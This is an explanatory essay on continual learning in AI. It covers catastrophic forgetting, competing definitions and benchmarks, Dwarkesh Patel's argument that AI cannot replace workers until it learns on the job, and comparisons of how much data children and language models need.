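# Continual learning: the gap between human and AI learning, and the benchmarks meant to show when it closes

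## What continual learning means, and how current AI systems learn

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from new experience while retaining what was learned earlier. People do it all their lives, and it accounts for much of an experienced worker's value. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly learn differently. A developer trains a model for weeks or months, then releases it in a fixed state. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters and how to tell if it disappears.

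Parth Asawa, a UC Berkeley doctoral student who leads a benchmark project on continual learning, uses a data engineer as his example in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk. On her first day, the engineer has to explore a large, unfamiliar database to answer each question from a colleague. By the tenth question, she explores much less. If we extend the example to six months, she knows which columns are unreliable, and when the company restructured the database in the third month, she dropped the habits that no longer worked and kept the rest.

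A language model given the same job on the same day will also need fewer exploratory queries as a long session goes on, because the results of earlier queries are still in its input. In a new session it has to start exploring from nothing again, unless someone has arranged for it to save notes. At the end of the six months, the model's weights are the same as they were on the first day.

### Training and release

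Those numbers are the model's weights. A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights begin as random values. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the network and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. The developer then trains the model on a narrower set of examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next, in which the developer scores the model's attempts and shifts the weights towards those that scored well.

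The developer then saves the weights and deploys the model for people to use. After that, the weights normally don't change. For example, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. The article adds that fixed weights protect the model, since malicious users could easily corrupt one that updated on every user's feedback.

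A developer can release a new model within six months, and that model may have been trained on records of how people used the old one. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* discusses a scheme in which a developer collects records of successful coding sessions and adds them to the training data for a new model every month. The post does not count this as continual learning, and the engineer's case suggests one reason. Each update combines the experience of many users and arrives on the developer's schedule, so what the model learned from one company's database in March may be missing from the April model.

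### Three places to keep experience

The context is the text a model has as input at a given moment, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the output of tools. Models can adapt to it without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three examples of an unfamiliar file format will often handle a fourth correctly. The context keeps material word for word, but only for the length of the session. Current models commonly accept up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and everything in the context adds to the computation needed for later steps.

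When a long task exceeds the context limit, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so the run can continue. The research institute Epoch AI uses compaction in a test where models repeatedly play a long board game. According to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, compaction happens at 250,000 tokens for most models, several times in a single playthrough, and an agent can carry specific information across only in its own notes.

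The compacting software is part of the harness, the program around a model that controls what the model sees, what it can do and what passes from one step to the next. When people say "the model" learned something, they are often describing the model and its harness together. Epoch AI found that, for some models, changing the compaction threshold could shift the score by one to three of the game's 21 objectives without any change to the weights.

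External memory consists of notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context. It survives the end of a session, but a note has no effect until it is loaded into the context, where it takes up room like any other text. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* defends notes as a practical substitute for changing the weights. In its example, a model has a context of 1 million tokens, uses 500,000 of them on each task, and writes 1,000 tokens of new memories per task. At ten tasks a day, the notes would fill the remaining 500,000 tokens in 50 days. The post's solution is for a successor model to inherit the notes and compress them. At that pace, the engineer's six months would produce about 1.8 million tokens of notes. A system can load only the notes that look relevant, but it may then miss useful ones.

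A model can also store experience in its weights through further training. The experience then takes up no room in the context and lasts until later training disturbs it. This requires a training run and usable data, and it risks damaging what the weights already encode. Getting enough data is difficult for a single user. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that attempts to update weights during use tend to end in either forgetting or very small updates because useful data is so scarce.

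A company with many users has more data to learn from. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes how the coding-tools company retrains its model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns the users' responses into a reward signal, adjusts the weights and checks the result for regressions. In a live comparison, the measure of how often the model's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. So although developers usually keep a model's weights fixed after release, they can update them.

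### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on something new can make it abruptly lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, in networks that were tiny by today's standards. People also forget, but in a different way. The Transformer article gives the example of its writer, who passed calculus twelve years earlier and expects to fail a quiz on it today, though no single new subject erased that knowledge.

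Two tasks are enough to see the mechanism. Train a network on task A until it does well, then train it on task B using only examples of B. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error on B. If L(A) and L(B) are the errors on the two tasks and η is the size of the step, the effect of one step on task A is approximately

ΔL(A) ≈ −η ∇L(A) · ∇L(B)

where ∇L, the gradient, is the direction in which an error rises fastest. When the two gradients point in conflicting directions their product is negative, and the error on A goes up. When they are at right angles, A is roughly unaffected. Nothing in the data for B pulls the weights back, so the damage can pile up over thousands of steps.

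In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), researchers ran an experiment of this kind on a language model. They taught it new facts, then tested abilities it already had, on a set of factual questions and a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, brought catastrophic forgetting on the older tests. So did LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. (The researchers' own method, which confines each update to a few memory slots, forgot much less.)

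*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a standard measure of forgetting. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on the first i tasks. If a model trains on task A and then task B, backward transfer is R(2,1) − R(1,1), the accuracy on A after training on B minus the accuracy on A just before it. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is R(1,2) − R(0,2), the amount that training on A improves accuracy on B before any training on B. A mathematician who picks up a new concept faster because of the hundreds she already knows has strong forward transfer. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this cumulative kind of learning, rather than forgetting, as the area where language models are still weakest.

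Its author argues that forgetting has become a smaller problem. Developers train large models in several stages on very different data, and this would fail if each stage destroyed the work of the one before. Wider networks also have gradients that are closer to right angles between tasks, which by the formula above means less interference. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists conflicting earlier findings. Among these, Luo and colleagues found that forgetting gets worse as models grow, with a drop of about 10% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and Haque found that some models degrade sharply while others barely change.

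The argument from training stages shows that interference is far from total, but it is weaker for a model learning on the job, meaning one that gets better at a particular role by doing it after deployment. A developer can mix old data with new and test the result before release, whereas experience on the job comes in whatever order the work does.

A fall in a test score may also overstate how much a model has forgotten. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

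### Stability and plasticity

Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting, but the difficulty is to keep old learning (stability) while still taking in new learning (plasticity). Measures that protect one tend to restrict the other. The engineer's restructured database requires both. In the version in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), columns disappear or are renamed, and a query that used to save time now fails. A system has to discard the outdated assumptions and keep the ones that still hold. Adding more memory does not help if the system keeps relying on the old entries.

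*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* introduces the term "catastrophic memorizing" for the failure to revise a belief when the facts have changed. The paper tests for this by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia to separate facts that changed from facts that did not. One method it tests, GEPA, rewrites the instructions in a model's prompt without changing the model's weights. Between the first update and the third, GEPA's score on changed facts rose from 0.18 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The model was small and all the scores were low, but the trade-off occurred when only text was updated, so it is not limited to methods that change weights.

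Asawa's own examples of failure also come from systems with fixed weights. One agent, forecasting bed frame sales, concluded from its feedback that its forecast was too high and lowered it. It then concluded that the new forecast was too low and went back to the first figure instead of trying something in between. This is a failure of stability, because the agent did not retain what it had learned from the first attempt. Another agent, working on medical cohort studies, dismissed relevant definitions as belonging to "a different study schema" that did not exist, so it could not learn from them.

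### Four abilities under one name

People use "continual learning" to mean not forgetting, learning from few examples, improving with practice, or changing a model's weights after release. Some existing systems do some of these things but not others.

A model with fixed weights and no memory keeps everything it learned in training but learns nothing further. In-context learning can work from a handful of examples, so it has high sample efficiency (improvement per unit of experience), but the model loses what it learned when the session ends. The weights of Cursor's model change several times a day and the changes last, but each one takes billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues report that the training signal is so noisy that progress shows only with large batches.

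A model can improve with practice without changing its weights. In one experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a model carried out chains of actions in an email program with the help of a written playbook distilled from earlier runs, and its success rate on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. Improvements can also be lost. In another experiment, using GEPA to tune a model's prompt for finance questions raised performance on them by almost 40%, but almost all of that gain disappeared after the next stage, on biology. Weights can also change without the changes accumulating. Another method in the study adjusts the weights for each input and then resets them, and in a test on company filings from successive years, its performance neither rose nor fell.

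### Three definitions and what they count

The older research literature focused on forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data, one whose character changes over time. Three more recent formulations are relevant to language models in use.

Asawa defines continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning" that is stable over long horizons. This means the system must learn from little data while it operates, and keep what it learns. He doesn't specify a mechanism, so learning through context, notes or weights can qualify.

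Writers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, have proposed a less demanding definition, in which an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates to its weights, context, memory, tools or harness during deployment. Learning efficiently and avoiding catastrophic forgetting make the agent a more effective continual learner, but the definition requires neither.

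In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI asks whether AI can improve at a task through repeated attempts, typically by managing its context rather than updating its weights. Epoch AI describes this as related to continual learning, so it is better read as a working test than as a full definition.

None of these sources sorts systems into a list like the following one, but their wording settles most of the cases.

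| System | Asawa | Persistent updates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, empty context each time | No | No | No |
| Fixed weights, one long session | Yes, if it learns from little and stays stable throughout | In a weak form, while the session lasts | Yes, if later attempts go better |
| Fixed weights plus saved notes | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes | Yes, if later attempts go better |
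| Weights retrained every few hours on billions of tokens | No, too much data for each gain | Yes | Unclear, since the usual test keeps the weights fixed |
| New model each month, trained on usage records | No | Doubtful, since the learning happens between deployments | No |

The definitions disagree about saved notes in a way the table row doesn't show. An agent that fills a directory with notes but performs no better for them has undergone persistent updates, yet it fails the other two tests. The definitions also disagree about the prompt tuned for finance questions. Its score rose over repeated attempts, which meets Epoch AI's definition, but the gain did not carry over to biology, so it does not meet Asawa's.

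## The argument that AI cannot replace workers until it learns on the job

The best-known argument for why continual learning matters is about jobs. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, set it out in June 2025 in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can do with their minds.)

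Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his show. He asked language models to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and write essays with him one passage at a time. These tasks are short and consist entirely of text, so they should suit a language model. Patel rated the results five out of ten, which impressed him, but he still paid a person to do the transcripts. He had no way to coach the models to do better, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

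Patel extended the argument in three later essays. He doesn't number its steps, but they are roughly these:

1. Workers are useful mainly because of what they pick up on the job, through context, feedback and many small corrections.
2. A model loses what it picked up when the session ends.
3. Written notes cannot carry enough of it into the next session.
4. Developers cannot make up the difference by training a model in advance on every skill a job needs.
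5. So AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people until it learns on the job.
6. AI that learns the way people do is still years away, and so is the replacement of most office workers.

When Patel co-wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs would be bad, so he would rewrite a paragraph and show the model his version. Its next suggestions could then be good, but it lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended.

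To show why notes are not enough, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one failed attempt and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries to play a Charlie Parker piece. No set of notes would get that student through it. He used the example again in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, as an argument against AI agents that write files for their next session.

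The saxophone example makes the argument look stronger than it is for office work. Playing a saxophone depends on movements that are hard to put into words, and the student in the example starts with no skill. A language model can already write, and some of what the data engineer learned in her six months, such as which columns are unreliable, fits in a sentence. Patel accepts that software engineering suits written summaries better than other work does, but he gives a counterexample from it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the compacted summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented this, so the example shows that notes were unreliable in mid-2025 but doesn't show that they can't work.

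Patel also estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had told him that even if progress stopped, white-collar work would probably be automated within five years, because data on each task is easy enough to collect. Most of the later debate is about whether data collected in advance is enough to automate this work.

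### Training one skill after another

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observed that AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings with automatic scoring. An environment might teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel sees a dilemma for anyone who expects AGI soon, because this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and AGI is not close if they won't. He points out that people don't practice with every program they might need before they start work.

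AI developers now pay doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked answers. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into programs. Millidge took the similarity as a reason to lengthen his own AI timelines slightly. Patel's other example is robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware must already be good enough for useful work. Since no AI learns that quickly, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

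The dilemma depends on inferring what companies believe from what they buy, but they could have other reasons for their purchases. Patel considers two, one being that the training is a step towards an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of that researcher will then work out how to learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

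The other reason is that, even if a model could learn a skill on the job, it may be cheaper to teach the skill once, before release, than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but not for the rest of the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a textbook problem for deep learning and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel's answer is that the lab would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, and so on, while a human assistant needs none of these pipelines.

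Patel's concession weakens the dilemma. If it makes sense to teach browser skills once and share them, a company that expected to have a human-like learner next year might still buy the browser training. The spending is therefore weaker evidence of what companies expect than he suggests. The argument then depends on how much of a job is specific to one employer, and Patel gives examples of this, like the macrophages, but no measurement.

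### Verifiable and grindable work

In his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds a reason why training in advance should work for some skills and fail for others. Researchers often say that AI will progress fastest in verifiable domains, where software can check the result, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts. Patel thinks a domain also has to be "grindable", meaning a developer can run it many times in parallel from the same starting point.

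Coding tasks can be repeated from the same starting point, and their results can be checked. For example, a developer can remove a feature from a software project and give a thousand agents identical copies with instructions to build it. Tests show which agents succeeded. Because all the agents started from the same place, the differences in outcome come from what they did, and training can reinforce the actions that worked.

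Everyday computer tasks are also verifiable. For example, one can check whether the right item arrived from Etsy. Yet Patel observes that AI has improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics. He argues that this is because a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, since Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can build copies of sites such as Gmail and Slack for agents to practise on, but this currently takes a lot of labour.

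Computer use is an imperfect test of the idea because Patel names two other causes of the slow progress: models see far less good visual data in training, and video fills up the context quickly. He also expects the obstacle to shrink once models can write convincing copies of these sites themselves. If computer use then improves rapidly, that would support his explanation.

The idea matters more for work that can't be rerun. A court case, a new business or an election campaign has a result that people can check, but it comes only once and may take months or years. A developer can't repeat the campaign a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it. Patel asks what environment would make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. AI companies are betting that enough training on grindable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to such work. Patel calls it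 an open empirical question whether they will. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse on longer contexts than they trained on, and takes it as a hint that the carry-over is limited. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

An employee's first six months in a job also can't be rerun for practice, because they happen only once, with one set of colleagues. So a model that learns on the job has to learn from scarce experience that it can't repeat. Letting it update its weights does not give it that ability. Cursor's frequent updates, for example, rely on data from a great many users.

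Patel also thinks AI companies waste an opportunity by not learning more from deployment. He estimates that they use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users. This does little to improve the models, even though companies could learn from these sessions what organisations need and which mistakes the models tend to make. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who reads case after case but has never been allowed to take an internship.

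### Researchers who see a similar gap

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to apply what one has learned to cases that differ from the training examples. If Sutskever is right, this explains why developers have to teach models so many skills separately. Saving what a model learns would then solve only part of the problem, because the model would still learn too little from each experience.

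Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, judges AI agents by the standard of an employee or intern, and he said in an October 2025 interview that they could not yet do the work of one. Willison quotes the interview in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to training in advance on more general grounds. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he says the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this. He is more optimistic than Patel about the technical difficulty and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though this is a founder's claim about his own method.

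### A score of zero for memory storage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the gap between AI and people. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing over a century of test results to see which abilities go together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. They then adapted tests designed for people.

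GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored 10 points in mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4, and 10 in reading and writing, up from 6. Both models scored 0 on long-term memory storage, which the researchers describe as the capability to continually learn new information. Its tests include recalling the gist of a story, repeating a short sequence after a delay, and applying a user's corrections consistently over time without a reminder.

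A zero is weaker support for Patel than it looks, because the tests measure something narrower than learning a job. The blog post *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI* distinguishes between storing experience and learning from it. A model with a good external memory could recall a story or follow a saved preference and still be no better at its tenth bed frame forecast than at its first. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation. They tested cognitive abilities, not economically valuable know-how.

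The total depends on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, which amounts to taking an ordinary average, so a model with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on memory storage would get 90%. The blog post mentions a critique by Fourati, who prefers a measure based on the generalised mean. If xᵢ is the score on ability i, as a fraction of full marks, this mean is

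M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 it is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak spots more. The same model would get 81% with p = 0.5, and its score would approach zero as p does. So someone who believes that a worker without long-term memory is nearly useless should choose a low p, and someone who thinks other strengths can compensate should choose a higher one. The test results can't settle who is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that, although psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, the choices of tests, weights and pass mark are specific to AI, and researchers should disclose them.

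The blog post also concludes that nobody can forecast AGI, because an ability stuck at zero has no trend to extend. Two models' scores on a ten-point scale are weak evidence for this, because a system can score zero whether it is far from passing or just short of it.

### Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's three systems

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) draw on cognitive science to reach a diagnosis close to Patel's. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", because human experts do the learning for them. Engineers collect the data, decide the order of training and rebuild the model when it fails. A bigger training set can't remove this dependence, because real life keeps changing and always produces cases that no one has seen before. The researchers suggest that this may explain some of the trouble companies have in putting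 AI to use.

Their proposal has three parts. System A learns from observation, as infants do when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language. Predicting the next word in a text is also this kind of learning. System A works well with huge amounts of data, but it cannot decide what to look at next and struggles to tell causes from correlations. System B learns from action, like a toddler who rolls and crawls before walking. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts.

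System A's predictions let System B plan instead of trying things blindly, and System B's actions give System A more useful data. Language models already get both kinds of training, but engineers fix the order beforehand, whereas a child with a new toy can switch in a moment from watching a friend to trying it herself.

System M would do the switching. It connects or disconnects System A, System B and a store of past episodes in response to internal signals such as uncertainty and prediction error. In the paper's notation it is a policy π(aᵐ | sᵐ), a rule that assigns a control action aᵐ to an internal state sᵐ. When a person sleeps, for example, the brain blocks most sensory input and movement while it replays memories. An AI might similarly stop acting for a while and train on stored episodes.

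Dupoux and colleagues say they can only offer a blueprint. Researchers have built fragments of System M, such as programs that explore out of curiosity, but no unified version. It is also unclear where to begin, because each system needs the others to be working already. The proposed solution copies evolution. As The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains, each simulated agent would learn over a lifetime with a fixed System M, and an outer process would improve System M over millions of such lifetimes by rewarding agents that learn quickly and robustly. This would require simulators that run faster than real time, with realistic physics and social behaviour. Developers would then face a form of Patel's difficulty, because they would have to replay whole lives in simulation before they had a learner that could cope with work nobody can replay.

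### Where the critics disagree

Amodei and Douglas disagree with Patel mainly about when continual learning will be solved. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In these remarks, neither man disputes that workers learn on the job or that AI would benefit from doing so. Both work for Anthropic, which may have unpublished results, and that is a reason to take them seriously, but the quoted remarks include no evidence that outsiders can check.

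Other critics think developers can train models for most of what a job needs. As Patel himself describes their view, models learn very inefficiently in training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. After that, the model only needs to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at this. If six months of work eventually fit into the context, the model might never need to update its weights.

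The first half of this view depends on the cost per session of teaching a skill, which is C/N if the teaching costs C and N sessions use the skill. N is enormous for Excel, so even an inefficient method is affordable. N may be a few hundred for one laboratory's way of preparing slides. Patel and these critics could agree on the formula and still disagree about how much valuable work has a small N. They also disagree about whether general training makes C small for a new skill, because a model that has practised thousands of tasks might pick up the laboratory's method from a few examples in its context.

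Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that learning is the main obstacle in most work. Replying to Patel's June 2025 essay, he guessed that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. He thought the agents of the time failed at software engineering for more basic reasons, such as getting confused. Greenblatt also sees no difference in kind between reinforcement learning and how people learn on the job. In both, the learner notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each adjustment, but it is improving at both.

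The startup Engram is trying something similar to what Greenblatt describes. Its founders say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train a separate model for each team, using small sets of added weights, so that it improves at what that team cares about. If a single team produces enough data for this to work, Patel's claim that users can't teach a model anything lasting would no longer hold.

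One reader of the December essay questions whether a worker should be compared with an individual model. Tens of thousands of copies could gather experience at once, and a developer could train the next version on all of it. Together, the copies might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a new job sooner. The reader concedes that this fails for skills such as winning a war, because no one can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. It also fails for the work that Patel calls ungrindable.

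Others think continual learning matters less than Patel believes. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects language models to have a "transformational impact" even if they stay at about their current level and never learn continually. His view is compatible with much of Patel's argument, since a technology can transform an economy without taking over whole jobs. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, which would make a separate solution unnecessary.

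### Forecasts of when the gap will close

Several people have attached dates to these views.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies release something they call continual learning | 2026 |
| *Prosaic Continual Learning* | Notes, memory and long context become quite useful as a substitute | 2026 and 2027 |
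| A writer of the scenario *AI 2027* | 50% chance of flexible learning during use | End of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | 50% chance that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | After another 5 to 10 years |

Patel's forecast for 2032 sets a high standard. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would. The *AI 2027* writer who commented on the June 2025 essay largely agrees with Patel about other abilities, but expects AI to take over the programming in AI research in about 2028. Advances otherwise due in 2032 could then arrive within the year. Patel doubts that an AI that learns poorly could work out how to learn on the job. Their dates therefore depend partly on what they expect automated research to achieve.

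The *AI 2027* scenario also describes an earlier stage, in which developers add a round of training every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. Cursor has already exceeded that pace with its coding model, in a field where feedback is plentiful. OpenAI took a different route in June 2026 with Dreaming, an update to ChatGPT's memory that runs in the background between conversations and combines what the system has stored about a user. Turing Post classes Dreaming as memory kept by the system around the model, not as evidence that the weights learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted this kind of progress. Dreaming would also meet the LessWrong definition of a continual learner, but Patel's saxophone example is an argument against relying on this sort of record.

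Douglas's prediction runs to the end of 2026. In August 2026 Patel still described continual learning as not yet working, and he gave no new date for it. The phrase "in a satisfying way" leaves room for dispute over what would count, as does Patel's prediction about what companies will call continual learning.

Patel has changed his mind more than once about what would happen when AI models could learn continually. In June 2025 he expected a huge jump in their value, because one model could combine what all its copies learned in different jobs. By December he thought progress would be gradual and competitors would soon copy the first company to succeed. In August 2026 he again expected the leader's advantage to grow, since the best model would attract the most users and learn the most from them. Customers would also find it hard to leave, because switching models would be like replacing an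 employee who has months of experience with the company.

He doesn't expect continual learning to be the last obstacle. In the December essay he predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He expects to be naming other abilities that AI still lacks by then.

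## How much experience people and machines need

Patel's argument relies on people learning much more than AI models do from the same experience. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that models are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans during training", meaning that they need about a million times as much data to learn the same thing. This is easiest to check for language, because researchers have published word counts for both children and models.

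### Words heard and words trained on

The usual estimate of how much language a child encounters comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about the same amount. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million.

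Recordings of two-year-olds give a roughly similar estimate. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, researchers recorded the surroundings of 84 children and counted a mean of 17,267 adult words a day, or about 6.3 million a year. At that rate, a child would hear 76 million words in twelve years. The daily count ranged from about 4,000 words for some children to 34,000 for others.

For the models, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a training set of 36 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of its two models and 32 trillion for the smaller. Using Qwen3's figure, the ratio is

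36,000,000,000,000 tokens / 100,000,000 words = 360,000

This ratio divides tokens by words. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Qwen3's training set is about 27 trillion words and the ratio falls to 270,000. The correction is rough because other languages split into tokens differently. The uncertainty about how many words children hear matters more. A child who hears 24 million words by age 12 gives a ratio of 1.1 million, and one who hears 84 million gives about 320,000.

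Patel doesn't derive the figure of a million in his June essay, but he refers to his previous essay, which appears to be *The data black hole at the center of AI*. There he assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens, which is within his range but over five times as many as in Qwen3's training set. Applying his method to Qwen3 gives a ratio of 180,000.

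### What the ratio leaves out

These ratios compare amounts of exposure. Comparing sample efficiency would require both learners to reach the same level, and they don't. Qwen3's training set covers 119 languages and dialects, while a 12-year-old may speak one or two. If the text were split evenly among the 119, each would get about 300 billion tokens, still more than 2,000 times what a child hears.

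The BabyLM results suggest that models can learn some language skills from much less text than large models use. The best entries in the first challenge learned from at most 100 million words, yet they outperformed Llama 2, which was trained on trillions, on the challenge's tests of grammar, language understanding and generalisation. They may still not match a child, since Warstadt and colleagues say that large models do worse than people on many evaluations.

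The models also read the same text repeatedly. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the challenge's standard tracks don't limit computation and allow ten passes over the text, so a model with a budget of 100 million words can process a billion.

A child's words also arrive together with sights, sounds and actions. A LessWrong essay, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, estimates how much information sight adds. Each optic nerve has about 1 million fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The estimate includes another 20% for the second eye, which mostly sees the same things. By age 12, after 200 million waking seconds, a child would have received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the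 child has received 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people born blind are about as capable as everyone else, although he believes vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data. Patel makes a similar point about deaf people who communicate only through signing and reading, and so take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. These examples are good evidence that the volume of sensory data is not what makes people efficient learners. They don't show that a model could do without sensory experience altogether, because blind and deaf people still move around and notice what happens when they act.

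*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a track that allowed images as well as 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the multimodal track beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry in a track for learning through interaction beat the text-only entries. A set of images falls far short of what a child experiences, so these results are probably better evidence about current training methods than about what children gain from seeing.

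### Learning a video game

Games allow a cleaner comparison because people and machines can aim for the same score. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 people online and gave each of them one of four Atari games they hadn't played before. The researchers told them which keys to use and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. They compared the players with DDQN, a neural network that learns games by reinforcement learning. They chose two games in which people beat the network's final score (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which the network beats people (Amidar and Stargunner).

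People did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they had passed the scores that the network reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture they also passed its score after 920 hours. In all the games except Amidar, they reached the level of a professional tester who had practised for two hours. (This is slightly generous to the players, since the study plots each player's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average.)

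The network played for 115 hours to reach its score, nearly 1,400 times as long as people played if "a few minutes" means five. Tsividis and colleagues call this comparison unfair because people start with a working visual system, while the network had to learn to see from scratch.

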